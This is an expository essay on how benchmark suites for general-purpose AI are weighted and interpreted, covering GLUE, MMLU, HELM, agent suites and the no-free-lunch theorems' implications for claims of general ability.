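# Choosing benchmark suites for general-purpose AI under no-free-lunch limits

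## What does a score on a suite of tasks say about a general-purpose AI system?

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many kinds of work without rebuilding it. The same language model may translate a letter, repair software and answer a question about tax law. Testers cannot try such a system on every problem its users might bring, so they pick some problems, score the results and publish a number. Readers then take that number as a measure of how good the system is.

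A task is the smallest unit of such a test and consists of one problem with a rule for scoring the result. A benchmark is a set of similar tasks with a common scoring procedure. A suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results appear together, usually under one overall score.

### The weighted sum

Each task t in a suite has a weight w(t), its share of the overall score, and the weights add up to 1. If s(t) stands for the system's score on that task, the overall score S is

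S = Σ w(t) × s(t)

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the suite. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, gives the same formula with probabilities in place of weights. The swap is harmless, since any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can serve as probabilities. A task distribution is an assignment of probabilities to tasks, which fixes how often or how heavily each one counts. S is therefore the score to expect from the system on a task picked at random according to w. Anyone who publishes a weighted average has chosen a task distribution, whether or not they name it.

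The weight given to each benchmark can determine which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 90 on a coding benchmark and 50 on a legal one, while system B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B leads 72.5 to 70. If coding gets three quarters of the weight, A leads 80 to 71.25.

S measures performance only on the tasks in the suite, so for readers who want to know about other tasks, it is an estimate. If the testers drew their tasks at random from a larger pool, S approximates the system's average over that pool, and drawing more tasks usually brings it closer. If they chose the tasks another way, S is still an average under some distribution, but it may be far from the average over any pool a reader cares about. Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who pick the problems used to test their own method may in effect be measuring its best case.

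### From GLUE to agent suites

The modern practice of reporting one number for many language benchmarks owes much to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). *GLUE* combined nine existing English datasets, on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. (It calls each dataset a task; in the terms above it is a benchmark.) The leaderboard ranked systems by the plain average of their nine scores. The smallest test set had 146 items and the largest about 391,000, so one item in the smallest set carried roughly as much weight as 2,700 in the largest. The average therefore implies a distribution in which each dataset is equally likely to be chosen and an item is then drawn at random from it. Probably few applications, if any, have that mix of work.

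GLUE was useful as a measure of progress for about a year. An early baseline scored 66.5, and by July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) then introduced a harder suite in *SuperGLUE*. They called for proposals, received about 30, and kept eight benchmarks after dropping those that untrained people found too hard or that a system built on BERT, a leading language model of the time, solved too easily. A low score on SuperGLUE therefore partly reflected the decision to select tasks that 2019 models did badly on. The team weighted all eight benchmarks equally, "lacking a fair criterion" for setting the weights.

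*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,079 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions, many of them from practice exams they found online. The overall score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count for more. A subject with the minimum of 100 questions gets 0.7% of the weight, compared with 1.75% if all subjects counted equally. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model in 2020, scored 43.9% overall, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

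Benchmark collections kept growing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) cites BIG-bench, the work of several hundred authors, as one example. For their own suite, HELM, Liang and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of what one might want to test before choosing any data. It covers kinds of use, called scenarios, and qualities to measure in each, such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity. They then implemented 42 scenarios and seven groups of metrics, ran 30 models, and listed what was missing, including nearly every language other than English. HELM is still incomplete, but readers can see from the list what its distribution gives no weight to.

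All of these are now outdated as tests of leading systems. Current suites tend to test agents, which are models that work through many steps with the help of a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists WebArena, which tests work on websites, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair, among the widely used benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and varied the scaffold as well as the model, because an agent's score depends on both. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars each. HELM's 17.4 million queries had cost $38,001 in commercial fees, plus about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test a single agent on eight such benchmarks. These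 costs keep the number of tasks small, so each task has more effect on the score.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for one current suite, version 5.0.1 of the testing company's Intelligence Index. The index has nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category gets 25%. Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks for an agent at a computer's command line, and HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, each get 10%, so one terminal task counts as much as about 15 questions. A benchmark's effect on the index also depends on how its scores are scaled. One benchmark is a rating from head-to-head comparisons of office work, which the company converts to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. This benchmark has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 200 rating points is worth 1.5 points on the index. Dividing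 by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 3 points without changing the published weight.

### Four purposes

People use suites to rank models, track progress over the years, choose a system for a job and judge whether a system is dangerous. A suite that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

A task that every model passes adds the same amount to every total, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Hernández-Orallo therefore suggests sampling from the range of difficulty where results are informative. A ranking also requires giving every model the same test. Liang and colleagues found that before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The original papers for two major models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. Changing the phrasing of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%,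 a wider gap than most leaderboards show between competing models.

Tracking progress requires using the same tasks every year, and the tasks must be hard enough that scores can keep rising. This conflicts with ranking, because testers who rank systems want to switch to harder tasks as soon as the top scores are close together. After a switch, a rise from 50 on the old version to 60 on the new one does not show ten points of progress unless someone has also run the old models on the new version.

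Someone choosing a system for a job cares about the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of tasks the system will meet in use. A law firm gains little from an index that gives a quarter of its weight to coding. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*, written when GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model, compares the buyer's position to looking at Olympic gold medallists without knowing their sports. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, adds in the article that the scoring rule can also fail to measure what matters, since a model may write a cold email that reads well but gets no reply. Artificial Analysis itself cautions that its index "may not apply directly to every use case".

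Averages are least suited to measuring danger, because one rare failure or one harmful skill may matter more than everything else the system does. A high score is also a bad result on some tests, such as a test of skill at producing disinformation. HELM has separate scenarios for disinformation, bias and toxic text. The Intelligence Index includes one benchmark that penalizes harm. It has 657 office-automation tasks, and a system gets zero on any task where it breaks a guardrail, a condition it was supposed to leave intact. But that benchmark has 5% of the weight, so a system that broke a guardrail on every task would lose at most five points out of 100 and could still rank near the top.

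### Can a finite suite stand for general ability?

Readers often take S as a measure of general ability, which is more than any of these purposes needs. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2020 workshop paper with a further version in 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has an odd assortment of rooms, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

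Raji and colleagues argue that if GLUE or ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, tested general understanding, we would expect a theory of understanding to have guided the choice of tasks. They find samples of convenience instead, and report that GLUE's makers chose its components through an informal survey of colleagues. They also object that every dataset reflects a point of view. GLUE covers only English, and ImageNet would look very different if its makers had searched for pictures in Hindi. Adding more data does not fix this, they argue, because "a large closed problem is not an open problem". The 2021 version presents the fault as one of construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability its users say it measures. They propose using narrower, well-defined problems and limiting claims to match.

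They accept that benchmarks are useful. They credit ImageNet with making the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s possible, and agree that results on it are a good guide to results on other image benchmarks, because the datasets' contents overlap.

The objection that suites are finite seems to me weaker than the objection that they are convenience samples. An opinion poll of a thousand people is finite too, but it tells us a lot about millions of voters because the pollster draws at random from a list of voters. Nobody has a list of all the tasks one might give an AI system, so a suite can't be a random sample of them.

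Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to keep the concept of generality and drop that of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a task environment Q, which is the earlier weighted sum with Q as the task distribution. They reject the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks will keep representing what matters and that a single inner capacity called intelligence explains the scores.

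Their evidence comes from comparing benchmarks. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that many treat as tests of intelligence, follow a different pattern from scores on LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers. A model that does better on the puzzles is not necessarily the one people prefer. They also report that the trends do not carry over reliably to OpenBookQA (question answering), StackUnseen (coding) or a test of extracting names and facts from text. This counts against treating the puzzles as a stand-in for all other tasks. It does not show that LMArena is a better measure, since its scores also depend on the particular mix of tasks its users bring.

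Breadth is only half of what Dhar and colleagues mean by generality. Two models can have the same average score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest, and a user would want to know the difference. So they plot success against difficulty, measure how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale, and use 1 divided by that spread as a second measure of generality. A small spread means that the model handles easy tasks and fails consistently above a certain difficulty.

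This second measure makes sense only for comparing models of similar average strength. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets a generality of about 3.5, while a stronger model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets only about 1.2. There is also an error in their argument that testing on n benchmarks instead of one cuts the estimation error by a factor of √n. Their intermediate bound has two parts, one that shrinks as each benchmark gets more examples and one that shrinks only as the number of benchmarks grows. The last step wrongly merges them into a single term that shrinks with both. The argument for using many benchmarks still holds, because with few benchmarks the second part stays large however many examples each one has.

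Raji and colleagues argue against "general" benchmarks and Dhar and colleagues argue for measuring generality, but both groups deny that a fixed collection of tasks can represent general ability, and both object to reading a high score as a sign of intelligence. Raji and colleagues would respond by giving up the claim to generality, while Dhar and colleagues would base it on a "diverse and representative sample of tasks" that changes as uses change.

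Someone still has to decide what the sample should represent. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who focuses on the first two sports fails at polo, while the one who optimises for generality does well at all three. But the second engineer succeeds because the task distribution, Q, already includes polo, and the example doesn't show how that engineer would do at swimming. Once someone specifies Q, a generality score becomes a claim about a stated range of tasks, which is close to what Raji and colleagues asked for. Spreading Q evenly over every possible task doesn't avoid the choice, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does better than any other on average under that distribution.

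## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about methods that learn from data or search for good solutions. The best known prove that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if each problem is equally likely. A method that beats another on some problems must therefore lose by the same total amount on the rest. Other theorems with the same name prove, without averaging, that every method fails on some problem.

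### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for supervised learning. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, and a function f gives each one its correct label, either yes or no. A supervised learning algorithm gets the correct labels of some inputs, the training set, and predicts the labels of the others. Its off-training-set error is the share of those other inputs that it labels incorrectly.

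Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a simple version of the result. In lighter notation than theirs, it is

E[L(A)] = 1/2 for every learning algorithm A

where L(A) is the off-training-set error and E is the average over all functions f, each with the same probability. An algorithm here is any rule that turns training data into guesses, however silly. Wolpert's own example is cross-validation, the common practice of holding back part of the training data, trying several algorithms on it and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. By the theorem, the two have the same average error.

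The theorem covers only unseen inputs, because if the training inputs counted too, an algorithm that memorised their labels would beat one that contradicted them. It also requires zero-one scoring, where a guess is either right or wrong. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that algorithms differ on average under other rules, such as squared error. For example, if yes is 1, no is 0, and answers in between are allowed, an answer of 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4. When all functions are equally likely, both labels are equally likely for an unseen input, so an answer of 0 or 1 has a higher average squared error of 1/2.

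### An example with three inputs

A small example has three inputs, a, b and c. A function labels each input yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. An algorithm gets the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c. Each function makes one task, with a score of 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the table, the rule "repeat" predicts that c has the same label as b, and the rule "reverse" predicts the opposite.

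| a | b | c | Repeat predicts | Repeat scores | Reverse scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | no | no | 1 | 0 |

Every possible rule is right on exactly four of the eight functions. The labels of a and b can come in four combinations, and a rule predicts yes or no for c in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. For each combination, two of the eight functions fit, one with yes for c and one with no, so any rule's prediction is right for one of them and wrong for the other.

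The tie can extend beyond the average to the whole distribution of errors. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

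Now suppose that only constant functions can occur, so the labels are all yes or all no. Only the first and last rows of the table remain. Repeat is right on both, reverse is wrong on both, and a rule that always predicts yes is right on one. The rules haven't changed, but the labels of a and b now determine the label of c, whereas in the full table they carried no information about it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection to the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent is that it assumes every function is equally probable. Under that assumption, past examples carry no information about new ones, however many there are. Learning is then impossible, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms are equally good.

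### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm looks for an input with a good value, such as a short delivery route. A function f gives each input a value. The algorithm looks up one value at a time and uses the values it has found to choose the next input. Write d for the sequence of values from the first m look-ups. For any two algorithms A and B,

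Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for A and B.

The reason is much the same as in the three-input example. If all functions are equally likely, each of the k possible values is equally likely at any input the algorithm hasn't yet looked up, whatever values it has already found. Every sequence of m values therefore has probability 1/kᵐ under every algorithm, so an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds a high one no sooner, on average, than one that moves downhill or picks inputs at random.

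The theorem requires finite sets of inputs and values, as is always the case on a digital computer. It counts only evaluations of new inputs, because an algorithm that kept returning to old ones would waste evaluations and score worse. It also does not measure computing time, so one algorithm may be much faster than another with the same score.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in ways that someone might care about. Wolpert and Macready point out that algorithm A may beat algorithm B by a wide margin on a few functions while B beats A by a little on many. Someone who wanted to avoid doing much worse than the other algorithm would then choose A.

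### When does the tie hold?

Nobody faces all possible functions, so it matters whether the tie also holds for smaller sets. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in their sharpened theorem that all search algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function that is also in the set.

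With three inputs, a, b and c, the functions with exactly one yes (yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-yes) form a closed set, because shuffling the outputs of any of them gives a function in the set. A search for the yes takes two look-ups on average, whatever order it follows. The set of no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes isn't closed, because shuffling no-no-yes can give yes-no-no, which is missing. On this set, a search that starts at c always finds a yes on the first look-up, while a search in the order a, b, c takes two on average.

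The two constant functions also form a closed set, since shuffling identical labels changes nothing. All search algorithms perform equally well on them because every look-up returns the same value, but the prediction rules in the table scored anywhere from zero to perfect on the same two functions. So the sharpened theorem for search doesn't carry over to learning.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show how rare closed sets are. By their formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed when there are three inputs and two labels. With ten inputs, 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ are closed. Little follows from this count alone, because the problems people work on are not a random set of functions. Their stronger argument is that in most applications some inputs are neighbours, and values change by only a limited amount between neighbours.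 Shuffling the values could put the highest beside the lowest and break that limit, so a set of functions that all obey it is not closed.

Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All search algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that contain the same values the same number of times, regardless of which inputs have them, are equally likely. With three inputs and yes-or-no values, the three functions with one yes must be equally likely, and so must the three with two, but the first group may be likelier than the second. The distributions that meet this condition have measure zero among all possible distributions, so one picked at random would almost surely break the tie. But the resulting advantage may be very small, and Igel and Toussaint promise only a "Free Appetizer". A broken tie means only that some algorithm beats another on some measure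 of performance.

For continuous quantities, there are almost no cases in which all search algorithms tie. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) studies random functions that give a real number to every point between 0 and 1. All search algorithms tie if the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution, but such functions are too erratic to model much, and a standard technical condition, measurability, excludes them. If the values also have finite variance, the only remaining case is a function with the same random value everywhere, which leaves nothing to search for. Auger and Teytaud had earlier reached a similar negative conclusion, though Alabert and colleagues find a gap in the earlier proof.

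Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so the 1997 theorem still applies to them. But in most of the functions it averages over, the value at one point is unrelated to the values at neighboring points.

### Every learner fails somewhere

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) distinguishes theorems that depend on how likely each problem is from theorems that don't, which he calls absolute. His example of an absolute theorem, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is that for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a precise version. If a learner sees at most half as many examples as there are inputs, then there is a problem on which its expected error over all inputs is above 1/4, while another algorithm makes no errors.

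Belot works with endless sequences of zeros and ones. A method reads the sequence one bit at a time and predicts the next bit, and it succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on. To construct a sequence that defeats a given method, one can simply make each new bit the opposite of what the method predicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction to argue that there is no cleverest learning machine. For any machine, one can build another that learns everything the first one learns and also the sequence that defeated it.

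Belot proves results of this type, which he calls "better-but-no-best". He also proves what he calls "evil twin" results, in which two methods never succeed on the same sequence. A method and its exact opposite are one such pair, because one is wrong whenever the other is right.

In this setting, a method also fails on far more sequences than it learns. Once it stops making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it learns corresponds to some finite beginning. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the method learns only countably many of the uncountably many sequences.

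Putnam's argument conflicts with the idea that all methods are equivalent, because one method can succeed wherever another does and in further cases too. The absolute theorems show that every method can be improved on in this way. They don't show how often a method will meet the sequences that defeat it, and a sequence that contradicts a particular predictor at every step may never come up in practice.

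### Matching the algorithm to the problems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions rather than as a description of the world. He gives more importance to a formula that holds for every distribution. It is the weighted sum from the previous section, with each function f as a task and the probability of meeting it, P(f), as its weight. Wolpert describes the sum geometrically as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the algorithm and one that depends only on the world. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems, meaning that it scores high on the tasks it is likely to meet. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have presumably produced algorithms that match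 the versions of the problem researchers care about.

In the three-input example, suppose each constant function has probability 1/4 and each of the other six has 1/12. Repeat is then right with probability 2/3, and reverse with probability 1/3. If the two alternating functions, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no, each have probability 1/4 instead, the results switch. Both distributions are equally uneven, so knowing only that the distribution is uneven doesn't help to choose between the rules. Wolpert makes the same point against critics who reply only that the real world isn't uniform. To justify an algorithm, one must say how the world differs from uniform and why this suits the algorithm.

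Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms have the same average performance if all distributions P get equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a similar argument in his 1996 paper moves the assumption of uniformity up a level, and so raises the same question of why all distributions should have equal weight. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption, and that his critics don't have to prove that the world is friendly to learning.

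They also object to treating an algorithm as a rule whose only input is data. Many standard methods also take a model, the set of functions the user considers worth trying. Learning theory can then guarantee that the method does nearly as well as the best function in that set, whichever set the user picks. A user who supplies the constant functions gets good results if the labels are constant, and is responsible for the choice if they aren't.

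The two sides agree on the main point, that data cannot justify a prediction without some assumption about the problem. They disagree over how much this should worry anyone. Wolpert finds it remarkable that no one has managed to write down the assumption behind cross-validation, but he still finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. Contests with hidden test data depend on the same assumption as cross-validation.

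### Real problems are far from uniform

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use Kolmogorov complexity to investigate what real problems have in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more. For k = 100, that is less than one in a billion billion billion.

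If all labellings were equally likely, the correct labels of a large dataset would almost certainly be impossible to compress. Goldblum and colleagues test this by using trained neural networks as compressors. The more probability a network gives to the correct labels, the fewer bits are needed to store them, though the total must also include the bits needed to store the network. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. For the images, they reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence. They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing when the labels are random and the dataset is large enough.

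They also claim that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on tasks very different from those they were designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which isn't true of columns in a table. The networks still performed well, and a mathematical bound based only on how much they could be compressed accounted for most of that performance.

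The team then measured the probability that GPT-3 assigns to number sequences generated by short or long arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias toward simple sequences. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple repeating sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, so GPT-3's bias may not come only from the regular patterns in its training text.

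Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common inference that a person must pick a special method for each problem. An algorithm can choose by testing the candidates on held-back data. They calculate that if it chooses among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, there is a more than 99% chance that the error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of the measured error. (The formula they cite gives 2.4 points.) Both figures assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the held-back data. In another experiment, they combined a small image network, which does well on small datasets, with a large one, which does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

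People collected the datasets in these experiments because they expected to find a pattern, so the datasets are probably more regular than real problems in general. But this bias can hardly explain such a large departure from a uniform distribution.

None of this refutes the theorems. Wolpert discusses earlier work that starts from a preference for short programs, and replies that it assumes a particular probability distribution P over problems. Goldblum and colleagues supply evidence for an assumption of that kind, but their evidence is about past datasets, and extending it to future ones requires induction, as all learning from experience does. A shared preference for simplicity is also too general to show which of two good systems is better at a given kind of work.

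### Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. He argued that people think they are general because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them, and said "there are lots of mathematical arguments for this" (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, name the no-free-lunch theorem as one such argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They conclude that artificial general intelligence is not feasible if "general" covers everything computable. In their restatement of the theorem, a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will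 do better.

The restatement is a different argument from the theorem. Wolpert and Macready set no limit on energy or computing time, and an algorithm with unlimited amounts of both would still do only as well as random search, because in their setting the values already found give no information about the rest. Specialists have no advantage under the theorem either, since averaged over all functions they do exactly as well as generalists and guessing.

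An introductory article by AISafety.info, a website about risks from AI, gives the usual reply, that "AGI is only required to perform well in one universe - ours". A system that exploits the regularities of this universe does worse in universes without them, but nobody needs it to work there. In the three-input example, repeat's success on the constant functions is offset by its failures on others, such as the alternating ones, but these failures don't matter if those functions never occur.

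The absolute theorems rule out a learner that succeeds on every problem that some learner can solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun by separating such universal intelligence from general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he accepted that no-free-lunch limits constrain any practical, finite system, but called brains "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but nearly all possible functions are patternless, so the size of that fraction doesn't show how many useful functions people can handle.

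Their own proposal depends on the same distinction. They want AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn tasks beyond human reach that have "utility". They added the utility condition to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. Anyone who defines general intelligence can add the same condition, and then the theorem no longer applies to that definition either. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether to call such a system general.

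Goldfeder and colleagues also make an empirical case for specialists that does not depend on the theorem. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structure, and research in which training a model on several tasks at once made it worse at some of them. Goldblum and colleagues point to a trend in the other direction, in which one type of network, the transformer, has taken over language and vision work that once needed separate designs. The two observations are compatible, since a broad system can contain specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it sent each job to a dedicated part, though someone testing it from the outside would still be testing one general-purpose system.

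## What do the theorems imply for choosing a suite?

The no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms, not suites, and they don't imply that one suite is as good as another. They matter for suites because anyone who tests two systems and calls one better is usually making a claim about tasks outside the test. The theorems show that such a claim needs an assumption about those tasks.

### From a benchmark to other tasks

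Whitley and Watson's *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem* applies the search version of the theorem to benchmarks. Each task is a function, and a benchmark is a set of functions. The benchmark's permutation closure contains those functions and every function made by shuffling their values among the inputs. If algorithm K beats algorithm Z on the benchmark, Z beats K by the same total on the rest of the closure.

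The earlier set of no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes can serve as a benchmark. Its closure has four more functions. The table shows how many look-ups two search orders need to find a yes.

| Function (a, b, c) | In the benchmark | Order c, b, a | Order a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-no-yes | yes | 1 | 3 |
| no-yes-yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes-yes-yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no-yes-no | no | 2 | 2 |
| yes-no-no | no | 3 | 1 |
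| yes-no-yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes-yes-no | no | 2 | 1 |

The order c, b, a needs 3 look-ups on the benchmark and 8 on the other four functions. The other order needs 6 and 5, so both need 11 in total.

Whitley and Watson conclude that comparing algorithms on benchmarks is meaningless unless researchers prove or assume that the benchmarks represent some class of problems. They add that a proof "virtually never happens" and that few researchers state the assumption. For example, they doubt that success on ONEMAX, a popular test in which an algorithm searches for the string of bits with the most ones, is good evidence of how an algorithm will perform on problems of practical interest.

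A win on a benchmark may still carry over to every task that matters, since the offsetting losses may all fall on functions that never arise in practice. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues that general methods are already specialised to the problems people care about, because researchers keep only those that work. He accepts that anyone who says "A outperforms B" should name the set of problems. The theorems allow A to be better on all problems of interest, but he calls that claim "almost incredibly strong".

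McDermott also warns against expecting a method that does well in one field to do badly in another. The theorem covers only functions that share the same inputs, and different fields usually have different inputs. A language model receives every task as text, so one could put coding and legal work into a single huge set of functions. Even then, the losses that offset its success at coding could occur on patternless functions and leave its legal work unaffected.

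Results on a suite can't show whether the suite is representative. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes the count in the three-input example. Whatever labels someone has seen, the functions that fit them divide equally among the possible labels at any unseen input. The same count applies to testing if the inputs are tasks and the label is the system that wins. If systems A and B are tested on 60 of 100 tasks and there are no draws, the other 40 tasks can turn out in 2⁴⁰ ways. A wins any given untested task in exactly half of those ways, even if it won all 60 tested tasks.

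Random selection helps with this problem. If A would lose 20 of the 100 tasks, the chance that a random draw of 60 misses all 20 is less than one in a billion. So winning all 60 is strong evidence that A would lose fewer than 20 tasks in the whole pool, whatever the tasks are like. But the testers need a list of tasks to draw from, and drawing at random doesn't show that the list matches the work a user has in mind.

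### What optimisation researchers found about benchmarks

The benchmarks people use are rarely closed under permutation, so they can rank algorithms. *No Free Lunch and Benchmarks* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Vose, 2013) extends the theory to such benchmarks and also considers restricted collections of algorithms, searches that stop after a set number of steps, and particular measures of performance.

Search orders can still tie under these restrictions. For example, a benchmark might contain only two functions, no-no-yes and yes-no-no. The order a, b, c needs three look-ups on the first and one on the second, while c, b, a needs one and three, so both total four. The order b, a, c needs five in total, so the benchmark can distinguish it from the other two orders, but those two remain tied. Whether a benchmark is informative therefore depends on which systems people want to compare.

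Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, worked through a complete small case with four points, each with a value of 0 or 1, which makes 16 functions and 24 possible search orders. Sroka counted the look-ups each order needed to find the lowest value, counting four for the function with no zeros. Every order needed a total of 30 look-ups across the 16 functions. But the orders no longer tie on the eight functions with a 0 at the fourth point, where, by Sroka's figures, any order that starts at that point needs 8 look-ups and the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needs 15.

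Sroka then made two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the original functions, and reports that they produced stable re-rankings of the search orders. Part of this may come from the scoring. In one example, the study gives an order three look-ups for the sum of two functions but four for a third function equal to that sum, although a fixed order must need the same number for both. The three equals the sum of the separate counts for the two parts, one and two. The study still illustrates a problem for suites, since splitting a task into parts or merging several into one changes how much each piece of work counts, and so can change the ranking.

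Different winners on different benchmarks show only that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking, and are not evidence for the no-free-lunch theorems. McDermott criticises a traffic-simulation study that found different winners across 42 experiments and presented this as proof that the theorems hold in its field. The theorems don't depend on experimental evidence, and 42 experiments are far too few to form the kind of set the theorems describe.

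### How large a shift can a lead survive?

Suppose system A leads system B by D on a suite, with all scores between 0 and 1. A buyer wants to know whether A will also lead under the deployment distribution. The total variation distance, V, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the suite and deployment distributions give to the same set of tasks. If coding has 25% of the weight in a suite but makes up 40% of a company's work, V is at least 0.15.

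V is also the share of the weight that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst move for A takes weight from tasks where A scores 1 and B scores 0, and puts it on tasks where A scores 0 and B scores 1. The gap on that weight goes from 1 to −1, a fall of 2. So if D′ is A's lead in deployment,

D′ ≥ D − 2V

and A stays ahead whenever V is less than D/2. At exactly D/2, the worst possible result is a tie.

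For a lead of 4 points out of 100, D is 0.04, so the guarantee holds only if V is below 0.02. Suppose the suite has 100 equally weighted tasks, and A alone solves 52 while B alone solves the other 48. Moving 2% of the total weight from A's tasks to B's ties them at 50 points each, and moving any more puts B ahead.

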